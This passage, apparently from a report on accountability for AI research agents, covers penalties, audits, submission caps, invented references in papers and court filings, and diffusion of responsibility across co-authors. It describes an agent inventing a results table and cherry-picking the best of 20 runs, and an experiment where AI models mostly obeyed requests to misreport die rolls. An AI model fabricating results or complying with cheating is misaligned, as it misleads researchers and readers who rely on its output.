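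Suppose a postdoc gains the equivalent of 25 hours' work from each additional paper, and a flawed paper wastes 200 hours of other people's time. After a 15-hour check, one paper in ten is still flawed, so the average paper wastes 20 hours of other people's time. Under a fault rule, the postdoc spends 15 hours per paper, gains 25 and keeps producing papers. If the postdoc also had to bear the harm, the burden would be 35 hours per paper, and the postdoc would stop.

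A fault rule makes operators slightly more willing to check. The formula above assumes strict responsibility, under which operators can incur the penalty even after a check. If a fault rule completely protected operators who checked, a check would save q × e0 × S and be worthwhile once q passed 0.075 instead of 0.10. But investigators can judge only the care they can observe. How often a driver looks in the rear-view mirror, an example from Shavell's later survey, is hard to observe, and so is how attentively an operator reads the log.

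Strict responsibility has its own difficulties. If q is 0.02, the penalty for 200 hours of harm would have to be 10,000 hours, or about five years' work. Research, unlike a pleasure drive, also gives much of its benefit to other people, so scientists held responsible for all the harm their papers did would publish too little. Retraction is probably the closest thing in publishing to strict responsibility, since a journal can retract an unreliable paper however careful its authors were, but it is a mild penalty for someone with 29 other papers.

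### Operators with little to lose

A penalty is limited by what a person has to lose. An established professor may lose a reputation built over decades, but someone who submits under a throwaway name loses only that name. If the penalty S is only 40 hours, a check saves at most 12 hours even when detection is certain, so a 15-hour check always takes more time than it saves.

Economists call people who cannot pay for the harm they cause "judgment-proof". One remedy in Shavell's survey is to hold a second party responsible, if that party has more to lose and some control over the first. This is a good argument for making the university answer for the postdoc's papers, because it could demand the run logs or withhold access to the agent. The remedy does not help with an operator who works alone.

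Another remedy is to charge for the risk in advance. In Shavell's example, a firm with $100,000 cannot pay for $1 million of pollution damage, but if that damage has a 1% chance of occurring, the firm can pay a tax equal to the expected damage, $10,000. A submission fee works somewhat like this tax. Shavell also discusses barring people with too few assets from a risky activity, but warns that this may exclude some whose work would do more good than harm.

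### Audits, caps and other measures

The measures differ mainly in which part of the calculation they change.

| Measure | What it changes | Effect in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Random audits | Raise q | Checking pays if auditors examine slightly more than one paper in ten and find four flaws in five |
| Required run logs | Lower c and raise q | The operator and an auditor can both trace a number faster |
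| A penalty for each flawed paper | Keeps S from shrinking as papers multiply | Checking saves 3 hours per paper even for 300 papers, still less than it costs |
| Submission caps | Limit the number of papers | At two a month, the postdoc could submit six in three months |
| Refundable deposits | Raise S for people with little to lose | A deposit worth 100 hours adds 0.6 hours to the saving at a q of 0.02 |
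| Cheaper checking tools | Lower c | A check as good as the 15-hour one pays if it takes under 3 hours |

*Randomly auditing research labs could be an affordable way to improve research* (Barnett, Zardo and Graves, 2018) simulated 100 laboratories that could publish more by taking less care. New laboratories copied the most productive ones. Without audits, standards collapsed in all but 0.2% of runs, and the chance of declaring a false hypothesis true rose from 5% to 67%. When auditors examined laboratories that together had produced 1.94% of papers, 95% of runs avoided this collapse.

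That is much smaller than the share required in the table, largely because of the simulation's assumptions. The simulated auditors reviewed a laboratory's whole history and closed it if it was among the worst third. Audited laboratories and their close relatives then automatically took more care, which accounted for most of the benefit. Real laboratories might not respond that way. Auditing an operator's whole output is still a good idea for agents, because an operator with 300 papers is then more likely to be caught than an operator with one. The audits cost an estimated $169 per published paper, more than the $114 of computing behind each Brisbane study.

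Auditors must also avoid punishing people for sound papers. If f is the chance that a sound paper draws a penalty by mistake, the saving from a check becomes (e0 − e1) × (q − f) × S, so wrongful penalties weaken the reason to be careful. Suppose auditors examined one paper in ten and relied only on an AI checker that found 80% of flaws but flagged 30% of sound papers, roughly as Luo and colleagues' checker did. The saving would fall from about 15 hours to 10, and a careful author would expect to lose more than 13 hours per paper to false alarms. A person therefore has to confirm each finding.

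arXiv's monthly submission limit took effect on 1 October 2026, and journals are adopting their own limits. According to Lawford, the *Journal of Public Administration Research and Theory* will allow each listed author three submissions a year from January 2027. *The Accounting Review* allows eight in 24 months.

Lawford argues that a cap also makes authors choose. If the quality of M papers is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the author can rank them correctly, the best K have an average quality of 1 − (K + 1)/(2(M + 1)). The postdoc's best six out of 30 would average 0.89, against 0.5 for all 30. But the postdoc had only skimmed the papers and couldn't have ranked them. A fabricated table or the best of 20 runs may well look more impressive than an honest result, so a careless operator could use the six places for the worst papers. A cap would at least leave the postdoc about ten working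 days for each paper.

Operators can also get around caps. If the three people on the dosing paper took turns submitting, they could post all 30 manuscripts on arXiv in five months instead of 15. Counting each paper against every listed author's cap prevents this, but *Position: Want Better ML Reviews?* (2026) suggests, without direct evidence, that teams would then remove minor authors from a paper rather than withhold it. Removing the colleague who corrected the dosing paper's language would make its author list more accurate, but removing the principal investigator would leave one fewer person to answer for the paper.

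A fee discourages weak papers only if authors have nowhere cheaper to send them. Fourie (2026), in *The Price of Submission*, found that 68% of the top 50 economics journals in a ranking of 500 charged one, compared with 2% of the bottom 50. A rejected paper can therefore move down the ranking to a journal that charges no fee, and take up more reviewers' time there. The AI conference IJCAI adopted a fee for 2026, according to *Position: Academic Conferences are Potentially Facing Denominator Gaming* (2026). That paper warns that agents could flood conferences with papers, but concedes that even a small fee could exclude researchers with little funding.

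A deposit would be fairer than a fee because careful authors would get it back, but they would still need the money up front. It would also do little unless someone looked for flaws. A deposit worth 100 hours' pay adds 30 hours to the saving from checking if detection is certain, but almost nothing if the chance of detection, q, is 0.02.

A quicker check has the advantage of working without a threat. Suppose an AI checker took half an hour and halved the chance of a flaw, from 0.4 to 0.2. At a q of 0.02, it would save 2 hours on a single paper, so it would be worth running. With 300 papers and one possible ban, it would save only about 21 minutes per paper, less time than it took. Following up false alarms would take more time, and some flaws will still be slow to find. A researcher interviewed in Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) warns that a single invented claim on page 10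 can invalidate an agent's whole output, and catching it may take deep expertise.

Castellacci and colleagues suggest that doctoral students submit annotated logs of their work with AI alongside the text. Supervisors could inspect the logs, and students would be encouraged to question the output instead of copying it. Journals could ask operators for similar logs, which would also give operators evidence that they had taken care. The logs are useful only if somebody reads them, so they would work well with random audits.

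### Would harsher rules make people hide their use of AI?

Many researchers already hide their use of language models. Castellacci and colleagues cite evidence that only 1.5% of medical manuscripts disclose it, and that disclosure lowers a manuscript's perceived quality by 0.32 points on a five-point scale. They argue that researchers will do the minimum if openness counts against them, however strict the requirement.

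Harsh penalties could make this worse. Suppose disclosing an agent's role leads readers to look harder and raises q from 0.02 to 0.05. For an operator who has checked the paper, disclosing then raises the expected loss from 1 hour to 2.5. If S rises fivefold to 2,500 hours, disclosing raises it from 5 hours to 12.5, so careful operators would have more reason to hide the agent too. Some might stop using agents altogether, and these would tend to be operators with reputations to protect, while people with nothing to lose would carry on.

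This is a strong argument against severe strict penalties, but a weaker one against accountability in general. If a documented check protected operators from the most severe penalties, careful operators could disclose an agent's role at little risk. A fault rule is therefore better for disclosure than strict responsibility, and a cap can limit the number of papers without punishing anyone for honesty. Journals would also have to stop marking papers down for disclosure. Castellacci and colleagues point out that researchers once resisted registering clinical trials in advance because they saw it as an admission that they couldn't be trusted. Within about a decade, registration became a mark of quality, largely because leading journals required and displayed it.

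Polinsky and Shavell recommend setting the penalty for people who report their own violations just below the penalty they would expect if they stayed silent, which encourages confession and hardly weakens deterrence. With a 500-hour penalty and a q of 0.02, the penalty for self-reporting would be just under 10 hours. An operator who finds an invented table after publication should therefore be able to retract the paper and lose little more than the time it takes to write to the editor.

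## Is there evidence that accountability makes people check?

In some laboratory experiments, people check an automated aid more carefully when they know they will have to answer for their accuracy. No published experiment appears to have tested this on operators of research agents, for example by telling half of them that someone would audit their run logs and comparing how many in each half read the logs. The closest evidence comes from flight simulators, scientists' careers after a retraction, and invented references in papers and court filings.

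### Students, pilots and auditors

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and automation bias*, gave students a simulated flight task in which they had to keep a target on course while watching a set of gauges. A computer aid warned them about problems, but it missed some and occasionally gave wrong advice. The gauges were always right. A student could go wrong by overlooking a problem the aid missed, or by following its advice when the gauges contradicted it.

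The researchers held some students accountable for their overall performance and others for the accuracy of their decisions. The rest were accountable only for their speed, only for keeping the target on course, or for nothing. Students accountable for overall performance or accuracy made fewer of these mistakes, while accountability for speed or steering did not help. A postdoc whom hiring committees will judge by number of publications is in much the same position as the students accountable for speed.

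The result only partly applies to research agents. A student could check the aid by glancing at a gauge, whereas tracing an agent's numbers may take two days. The students also knew someone was watching their performance, but an operator may reasonably expect that nobody will ever look. People also have good reason to rely on an aid that usually works. In *Automation*, a report on the same line of research, people responded correctly to 88.67% of ordinary events with an aid and 83.68% without one.

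Experienced professionals may respond less than students. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had airline pilots fly simulated flights with similar traps, and making the pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance. But pilots who said they felt accountable for how they used the automation double-checked it more often and made fewer errors. The researchers found this link only afterwards and had not assigned the feeling at random, so careful pilots may simply tend to feel accountable.

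*Accountability Keeps Decisions More Honest – Sometimes – Says Study of Two Professions* (INFORMS, 2000) describes a study of how far auditors and salespeople distorted new information to favour the option they already preferred. Accountability reduced the distortion somewhat among salespeople but not at all among auditors, who distorted less to begin with and seemed to act as if they were always accountable. If scientists resemble auditors, another declaration on the submission form will change little for the conscientious ones, but it could still affect people who have never thought of the agent's errors as their own.

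### Answering to whom, and for what

Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed many such experiments in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*. They concluded that accountability is most likely to make people think hard and critically if they learn of it before forming an opinion, and if the audience:

- has views that they do not know;
- cares about accuracy;
- cares about how they reached a judgment more than about the particular outcome;
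- is reasonably well informed;
- has a legitimate reason to ask.

The principal investigator's signature on the dosing paper meets few of these conditions. The investigator signed once the manuscript was finished, and the journal asked for a promise of responsibility rather than an account of who had traced the main table. The investigator could also probably guess the audience's views, since authors generally expect editors to prefer a clear positive result. Lerner and Tetlock also found that people who learn that they must justify themselves only after committing to a position tend to defend it. A principal investigator who receives a letter from a worried reader is therefore likely to defend the paper rather than look for faults in it.

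An audit that the university announced before the agent ran would fit the conditions much better. The auditor would not prefer any particular result, would ask how the laboratory had checked the numbers, and could read the run log. But Lerner and Tetlock caution that accountability cannot improve the judgment of people who lack the knowledge to do better. A postdoc new to the field might search long and honestly and still not recognise the copied method.

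### Paying people to catch an AI system's mistakes

Newer experiments replace the automated aid with an AI system and vary what people gain by checking it. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) had 731 people solve mazes across five experiments with help from a simulated AI that sometimes suggested the wrong exit. People accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the explanation made mistakes easy to see or when a correct answer earned a larger bonus. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises people who review code written by agents, drawing on research of this kind in which participants engaged more when checking took less effort or the consequences of a mistake were more obvious.

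These results support the basic assumption of the checking calculation, that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefit to them. They are much weaker evidence of how large the effect would be for scientific papers, because a maze takes minutes and the bonus is certain, while a retraction may come years after publication or never.

Encouraging people to check may also have little effect on how many errors they find. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes an experiment in which people spent about an hour judging an AI assistant's answers. The researchers promised some of them £6 if another AI system became at least 10 percentage points more accurate by imitating their method. Participants tended to grow more confident in the assistant's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong. An operator who spends an afternoon checking a manuscript could likewise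 become more confident in an invented table, particularly if they do background reading rather than examine the code.

Interviews suggest that people outside research also check more when someone may challenge them. *Making Generative AI Workable at Work* (2026) reports interviews with people who use AI in small businesses in Kenya and Nigeria. One sales and marketing lead looked up sources even for output that seemed right, so they could defend it. But people describe their own habits generously, and nobody compared the interviewees' accounts with what they did. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a mathematical model, in which rewarding workers for checking makes them less inclined to pass on AI output unread. This is a prediction based on assumptions about how workers behave, not an observation of real workers.

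### What a retraction costs, and who pays

Scientists already face a penalty for publishing flawed work, and several studies have measured it by comparing researchers who had a paper retracted with similar researchers who did not.

In *The Retraction Penalty*, Susan Feng Lu, Ginger Zhe Jin and colleagues (2013) found that one retraction reduced citations to an author's earlier papers by an average of 6.9% a year compared with closely matched papers. The loss affected papers published up to ten years before the retraction, but there was no such loss when the authors had reported the error themselves. This leniency is close to the discount for self-reporting that Polinsky and Shavell recommend, and scientists seem to have arrived at it without a formal rule.

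In *The career effects of scandal*, Azoulay, Bonatti and Krieger (2017) found that citations to scientists' earlier work fell by about 10% after one of their papers was retracted. Eminent scientists lost more than others when the retraction was for fraud or misconduct, but the study found no sign that eminence made a difference after an honest mistake.

Within teams, *The Reverse Matthew Effect* (Jin, Jones and colleagues, 2019) found that a retraction did little damage to eminent authors but substantially reduced citations to less eminent authors' earlier work, especially when they had an eminent co-author. This is compatible with the previous result, because readers may give a famous author the benefit of the doubt when they do not know who was at fault, but judge that author harshly once an investigation has found fraud.

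If the journal retracted the dosing paper without explaining who had done what, the postdoc would probably lose more than a well-known principal investigator. That is bad for deterrence, because the principal investigator has more power to insist on checks for all 30 manuscripts. The losses can also go beyond citations, as they did for the Hong Kong professor who resigned two posts over a student's references. *Characterizing the effect of retractions on publishing careers* (Memon, Makovi and AlShebli, 2025) looked at whole publishing careers and found that less experienced authors were particularly likely to stop publishing after a retraction.

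All of this evidence measures the penalty, but it does not show that fear of the penalty led anyone to check a paper more carefully. A postdoc who has never heard of a 6.9% loss cannot be responding to it.

Fanelli, Costas and Larivière (2015) come closer to measuring the effect of rules in *Misconduct policies, academic culture and career stage, not gender or pressures to publish, affect scientific integrity*. They compared 611 papers retracted in 2010 and 2011 with 1,181 other papers from the same journals. Retraction was more likely for authors in countries without national policies on research integrity, for those in countries that pay researchers cash for publications, and for those early in their careers. The result suggests that such policies may help, but countries that adopt them may also train their scientists better or make it easier to criticise a senior colleague. A retraction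 also requires someone to notice the problem, so the study cannot fully separate how often papers are flawed from how often flaws are discovered.

### Invented references after 2023

ICMJE told authors in 2023 that they were responsible for whatever AI contributed to their papers. Hallucinated references then became far more common.

The best-known figure comes from *Fabricated citations* (Topaz, Roguin and colleagues, 2026), the letter to *The Lancet* that identified the 2,810 affected papers, most of which journals had not acted on. The share of biomedical papers with at least one invented reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025, and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026). Topaz and colleagues found 4,046 invented references in total,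 a count that *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) confirms. About 91% of the affected papers had only one or two.

Topaz and colleagues checked whether each reference's database identifier matched its stated title, then searched four databases for any that did not match. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* reports that the system was right about 91% of the references it flagged as fake, so perhaps 360 of the 4,046 flagged references are real. The team did not estimate how many fake references it missed, and Practical Neurology points out that the audit left out references without a PubMed identifier. Software that invents a paper will often fail to supply a working identifier, so the audit probably missed a great many.

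In a second audit, *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimated how many references were invented by searching for the titles of 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. Such a search always misses some real works, so they measured how far the share of missing titles had risen above its level before ChatGPT. By August 2025 the excess was 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on the biology server bioRxiv, 0.27% in published biomedical papers, and 1.91% on SSRN, which hosts working papers in social science and law. They estimate that those four collections had about 147,000 invented references in 2025.

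The 0.27% figure for published biomedical papers is about one reference in 370. Topaz and colleagues found about one in 24,000, averaged over a period that includes months in 2023 when the rate was low. Differences in method must explain much of that gap, and the true level is quite uncertain. Both teams agree that the steep rise began around mid-2024. Smaller counts also show an increase. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) reports three invented references in the 2025 proceedings of the main US conference on computing education and 17 in the 2026 proceedings, each confirmed by hand.

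Announcing that authors are responsible was not enough to prevent the rise, but holding them responsible may still have made them more careful. The use of AI grew enormously over the same period, and the figures above are shares of all papers, including those whose authors never used a language model. Suppose authors used AI to find references for 2% of papers in 2023 and 40% in 2026, and that the share of those papers with an invented reference halved, from 1.8% to 0.9%. The overall rate would still have risen tenfold, from one paper in about 2,800 to one in about 280, even though users had become more careful or had better software. Nobody has published the figures needed to tell whether something like this happened.

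Authors also had little reason to take the announcement seriously. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of the invented references submitted to arXiv passed moderation. They also followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints into journals and found that 85.3% of the invented references remained in the published versions. Very few were ever corrected, so the years since 2023 have mostly tested responsibility without consequences. In *Academic journals' AI policies fail to curb the surge in AI-assisted academic writing*, He and Bu (2026) compared journals with and without rules on AI and found that AI-assisted writing had grown in both groups, with no significant difference between them. The study measured how much authors used AI, not how carefully they used it, but rules that didn't reduce use seem unlikely to have made authors more careful.

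Zhao and colleagues found invented references most often in papers by one author or a small team, and by people with few earlier publications. On arXiv, last authors on affected papers had published 62.1% less before 2023 than last authors on comparable papers. A person who writes alone cannot blame a colleague, so sole responsibility evidently does not guarantee that someone will check the references. Such authors also have nobody to catch their mistakes, may know the literature less well, and have less reputation to lose. It is unclear from the data which of these matters most.

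Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, both former editors of leading medical journals, argued in *The Lancet* that journals should retract any paper with a hallucinated reference, partly because authors might then check their references more closely. This prediction is plausible but untested. Topaz told Retraction Watch that a correction may be more proportionate if the reference is incidental. If journals act on fewer than 2% of affected papers, replacing corrections with retractions would change the penalty for very few people, and screening every reference list on submission would probably have a larger effect.

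### No measured effect of arXiv's ban yet

arXiv's one-year ban is a better test, because it is severe and became public on a known date, 14 May 2026. Nobody appears to have published rates of invented references from before and after it. Zhao and colleagues' data end in August 2025, so they supply a baseline but no result.

Someone could extend their series and compare arXiv with bioRxiv and SSRN, where arXiv's ban does not apply. If invented references became much rarer only on arXiv, the ban would be a likely cause. If they became rarer on all three at once, better search tools, such as those Tay tested, would be the more likely cause.

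The comparison would have to include rejected submissions, because a server that screens more strictly will post cleaner papers even if authors check nothing. Zhao and colleagues had access to 30,981 rejected submissions and found invented references in them at about 4.5 times the rate in accepted papers. Other penalties also arrived at around the same time. ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, ran an automated reference checker for its 2026 meeting and rejected papers with confirmed invented references, although the checker also raised many false alarms, according to *HALLMARK* (2026). Computer scientists who post on arXiv often submit to such conferences, so either the ban or the risk of rejection might have made them more careful. arXiv's monthly submission limit, which began in October, may also have changed who submits. The cleanest evidence would therefore come from the summer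 of 2026, before the limit, though many authors may not have heard of the ban by then.

### Lawyers and invented cases

Lawyers provide the closest comparison outside science. In US federal courts, a lawyer who signs a filing is responsible for it, whatever tool produced the citations. Judges have been fining lawyers for citing cases invented by AI since June 2023, when two lawyers in New York received a $5,000 penalty.

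Damien Charlotin, who teaches at HEC Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about AI-hallucinated material. It held 712 decisions in late December 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025) and 2,334 by 23 November 2026 (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026). Pfefferkorn, in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, observes that the problem persisted even though courts issued standing orders on AI and bar associations published ethics opinions and ran training courses.

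The total number of decisions in the database can only go up, because each decision stays there for good, and several other things would raise it even if every lawyer had become more careful. So the rising total doesn't show that fines do not work.

The most important unknown is how many filings involve AI. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports a survey of summer associates at law firms in which 96% said in 2026 that they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted the US entries involving lawyers in Charlotin's database and found 14 from 2024 and 361 from 2026 up to early October. If lawyers' AI-assisted filings had grown more than 26-fold in that time, the number of detected inventions per AI-assisted filing would have fallen. Judges and opposing lawyers have also learned to look for invented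 cases, so they probably catch a larger share.

Most people in the database do not face a lawyer's penalties either. Of 1,492 US entries in October, 885 (59%) concerned people representing themselves, who have no licence to lose. In *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, the barrister Matthew Lee (2026) puts self-represented people at 64% of his British collection and lawyers at 18%. He warns that such shares do not show which group makes more errors.

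Even for lawyers, the consequences of a listed case are often mild. Among the 587 US entries that involved a lawyer, Vaquill found a professional sanction in 116 and a sum of money in 158, with a median of $3,000 and a maximum of about $110,000. Some entries record only a warning. A busy lawyer may earn $3,000 in less than a day or two, although the embarrassment and the client's reaction may well hurt more. Judges also do not always punish everyone who signed. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a Delaware judge fined only two of the three lawyers who had broken the rules of conduct. The third had received the brief at the last minute but still accepted responsibility for it.

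The latest figures seem to show a decline. Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth by 23 November. At that pace the fourth quarter would end at about 200. Neither the rising total nor this apparent decline proves whether fines work.

The decline is probably smaller than it looks. The four quarterly figures total 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from before 2026, but the database held only 712 at the end of December 2025. Charlotin must have added more than 200 older decisions during 2026, and will presumably find more from this autumn. Decisions also come weeks or months after the filings they concern.

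Charlotin largely credits better AI tools for the fall. If that is right, invented citations are becoming a poor measure of whether anyone checks. A lawyer whose software retrieves only real cases can file a brief without reading any of them and never appear in the database, even if the cases do not support the argument. The same will be true of scientists whose agents check their own references. To learn whether accountability makes operators more careful, researchers will need to measure checking directly, for example from records of who opened the run log and what they reran.

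Courts can also catch mistakes much more easily than journals can. Every brief has an opponent who gains by finding a false citation and can show it to the judge within weeks. A peer reviewer gains nothing by looking up 60 references, and readers of the dosing paper had no access to the code behind its main table. If penalties turn out to have made lawyers more careful, a journal that copied the fines should expect a weaker effect unless it also gave someone an opponent's incentive to look for errors.

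## Do these rules stop responsibility from being diffused?

These rules only partly stop responsibility from being diffused. They make all three authors responsible for the dosing paper, so none can easily disown it afterwards. But they don't settle who should open the run log before submission, and each author can hope that another will. Psychologists call it diffusion of responsibility when each member of a group does less because others could act.

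People often use "diffused responsibility" for three separate problems. Many people may each have contributed a little to a bad result, so that none of them seems clearly at fault. Perhaps nobody had the knowledge or control that blame requires. Or people may blame one person who had little real control. All three problems arise in the dosing case, but they concern different people and different flaws in the paper.

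### Many hands

When many officials contribute to a decision in different ways, it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible for it. Thompson (1980) made this point about government and extended it in *Designing Responsibility* (2017) to oil spills, bank failures and other disasters in large organisations. Punishing individuals for the whole disaster is unfair to those who could not have prevented it, but punishing only the organisation treats everyone in it as equally guilty or equally innocent.

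Thompson calls this "the problem of many hands" but thinks individuals escape responsibility too easily, through weak excuses such as "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have." The principal investigator might say this about signing the dosing paper, since the postdoc could have found another senior name. But if that excuses the principal investigator, it excuses every possible replacement too, and nobody is responsible. Ignorance is also no excuse if it was deliberate or negligent. To be responsible, a manager need not have foreseen the particular mistake, only that mistakes of that kind were likely. This standard is stricter than the US misconduct rule, which depends on what the person actually knew.

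Responsibility is also easier to assign when the outcome is described narrowly. In Thompson's example, it may be impossible to say who caused the environmental harm from an oil spill, but possible to say who skipped the usual precautions in drilling the well. The patient's injury in the dosing case involved the authors, the developer, the peer reviewers, the doctor and the hospital. Far fewer people were responsible for publishing a table that no code had produced. The postdoc submitted it and the principal investigator approved it, and either could have discovered this.

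The problem of many hands is therefore smaller than it looks in the case of the table, but it remains in the case of the patient's injury. Thompson accepts that the harm an organisation does can exceed the sum of its members' faults. Skimming a manuscript is a modest lapse, but the wrong dose may have done the patient permanent damage.

### Was anyone able to prevent it?

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) argues that people can fairly be held responsible for a machine only if they know what it will do and can control it. An operating manual normally meets this condition by telling the operator how the machine will behave, and the operator accepts responsibility by using the machine as described. If the machine doesn't behave as described, the manufacturer is responsible.

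A machine that keeps learning while it works upsets this arrangement. Matthias imagines an office lift that adapts to traffic and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, causing the executive to miss an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since leaving the factory. Matthias concludes that such cases leave a responsibility gap, in which nobody had enough control to be blamed.

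In the dosing case, the copied method comes closest to such a gap. The log contained no sign of it, the postdoc had no particular reason to suspect it, and the developer never saw the paper. The invented table is different, because anyone who searched the log for its source would have found none. The developer could also have measured how often the agent invents results, even without knowing which papers would contain them.

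Having a person verify everything the machine produces might close the gap. Matthias rejects this solution for a program that diagnoses lung cancer, because the program is meant for places with no experienced pathologist, and a hospital that had one would not need it. This objection is weaker for research agents, because an agent whose work takes two days to check still saves a great deal of time if the study would have taken a person several months.

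In *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener (2024) denies that such gaps exist. Kiener argues that a person must answer for a harm if they caused it and had a duty to guard against it, even if they did nothing wrong. The main example, borrowed from the philosopher Bernard Williams, is a lorry driver who runs over a child through bad luck. The driver deserves no blame, but he would show the parents contempt if he dismissed the death as nothing to do with him. They are entitled to ask what happened and whether he took care. By the same reasoning, the postdoc owes an answer to the researchers whose method the agent copied, even if a careful search would have missed their paper. The principal investigator and the developer's engineers may owe one too. Kiener therefore sees an abundance of responsibility rather than a gap. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) also denies that autonomous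 AI creates a gap.

Kiener's argument seems right about explaining and correcting a paper. It does not cover penalties or compensation, because a person who took proper care can answer for a harm without deserving blame or owing money. Matthias's gap can remain in those cases, and society already fills some such gaps through insurance and taxes. Kiener also admits that an abundance of responsible people is hard to manage. If the postdoc, the principal investigator and several engineers all owe the uncredited researchers an answer, each may wait for someone else to write the letter.

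### Blame for the nearest person

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes the opposite danger, that the human nearest to a highly automated system can absorb the blame when it fails. This protects the technology and the people who designed it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. After the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, the press blamed the operators, who had shut off pumps that would have cooled the reactor. But a valve had also jammed open, the control room had no direct display of the cooling water's level, and managers had let a clogging problem continue for weeks.

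The postdoc is not a very good example of a moral crumple zone, because he or she chose to run the agent, skim the manuscripts and submit them. That would change if the principal investigator had demanded ten papers a month. The principal investigator fits even less well, because the head of a laboratory can stop a paper. The third author fits best, because this colleague had no part in the analysis but could receive the same arXiv ban as the other two.

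Joint responsibility can make people accountable for work they had little control over. It can also fail to get anyone to check the paper, even when every author faces the full penalty.

### Three responsible authors and no check

Suppose checking a paper takes c = 15 hours and each author expects to lose L = 30 hours if nobody checks it. The value of L is the time a check saved in the earlier calculation when a flaw had a one-in-five chance of leading to a penalty. A sole author always checks, because checking takes 15 hours and avoids an expected loss of 30.

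With several authors, one check protects everyone, so each would like a check to happen but would rather someone else did it. Game theorists call this the volunteer's dilemma. If there are n authors, the chance that nobody checks follows in four steps:

1. Let x be the chance that any one author does not check. The chance that none of the other n − 1 authors checks is then x^(n − 1).
2. An author who checks loses c hours. An author who doesn't check expects to lose L × x^(n − 1) hours.
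3. If checking cost less than not checking, everyone would check, and no single author's check would be needed. If it cost more, nobody would check, and checking would become worthwhile. The authors' behaviour is stable only when the two are equal, so c = L × x^(n − 1), which gives x = (c/L)^(1/(n − 1)).
4. Nobody checks if all n authors leave it to the others. The chance of that is x^n, or (c/L)^(n/(n − 1)).

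| Authors | Chance that a given author checks | Chance that nobody checks | Expected hours lost by the whole team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 15 |
| 2 | 50% | 25% | 30 |
| 3 | 29% | 35% | 45 |
| 6 | 13% | 44% | 90 |

Adding authors makes it less likely that anyone checks. In a very large team, the chance that nobody checks approaches c/L, or 50%. The team's total expected loss also grows, because each author expects to lose 15 hours whether they check or not.

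Each author in the table bears the full loss of 30 hours. If three authors split that loss, each would stand to lose only 10 hours, and none would spend 15 hours on a check. Raising the penalty to 300 hours for each author would reduce the chance that none of the three checks to about 1%.

Naming a checker solves the problem without a larger penalty. If all three authors know that the principal investigator is supposed to check and the other two won't, the principal investigator is in the same position as a sole author and will spend 15 hours checking to avoid an expected loss of 30. The other two then have no reason to check, so the arrangement is stable, and the team loses 15 hours instead of 45. But naming a checker doesn't help if the expected loss is smaller than the time checking takes. At the more realistic detection rate of one in 50, L would be only 3 hours, and even a sole author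 would skip the check.

The calculation assumes that the authors decide without consulting one another, stand to lose the same amount of time, care only about their own time and all behave alike. It also assumes that one check removes the whole loss. Real co-authors can ask who has traced the table, although they may accept a vague answer such as "we've been through it". The third author probably could not check the analysis in 15 hours, so the dosing paper is closer to the two-author case.

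Evidence on invented references also seems to point the other way. Zhao and colleagues found them most often in papers with one author or a small team. Those authors also tended to be less experienced, so the finding doesn't refute the model, but it is a reason not to use the model to predict how often real teams fail to check.

### What people ask a machine to do

Handing work to a machine can also make people less honest. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025), people privately rolled a die ten times and reported the results. Each roll paid the reported number in cents, so people could earn more by lying. Some reported their own rolls, while others delegated the reporting to a machine.

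People's honesty depended heavily on how they instructed the machine. About 95% of those who reported the rolls themselves told the truth. That fell to about 75% when people had to specify which number the machine should report for each roll, and to about 50% when they chose a set of examples for it to learn from. When they set a dial somewhere between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", only about 15% chose full accuracy. This experiment had 597 participants, and a version with 801, in which people could choose whether to delegate, produced very similar results.

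The likely explanation is that a vague instruction lets people benefit from a lie without telling it or even explicitly asking for it. A postdoc who would never type a false number into a table might still tell an agent to get the strongest result it can. If the agent then chose the best of 20 runs, it would be doing what the postdoc had implicitly asked for.

The dial results probably overstate the effect for research agents, which usually take instructions in ordinary language. When Köbis and colleagues had 390 people write their instructions, about a quarter asked for some cheating, much the same as with explicit rules. The researchers found no evidence that participants asked machines to cheat more than they asked other people to. The temptation therefore seems to come from being able to get someone or something else to lie without saying so, which a principal investigator can also do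 with a postdoc.

People and machines differed more in how they responded. About half of the human assistants fully refused when told to cheat, even though the experimenters paid them to comply, while the AI models overwhelmingly obeyed. Those models, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are old, and newer ones may refuse more often. Explicitly forbidding this particular kind of cheating reduced it the most but usually did not eliminate it. When many people share the work in an ordinary laboratory, any of them may refuse. A research assistant told to fill an empty results table might object or tell someone, and a laboratory that replaces the assistant with an agent may lose that protection.

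### When the many hands are AI agents

A research agent is often a team, as the Brisbane system was. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested whether responsibility can get lost inside such a team.

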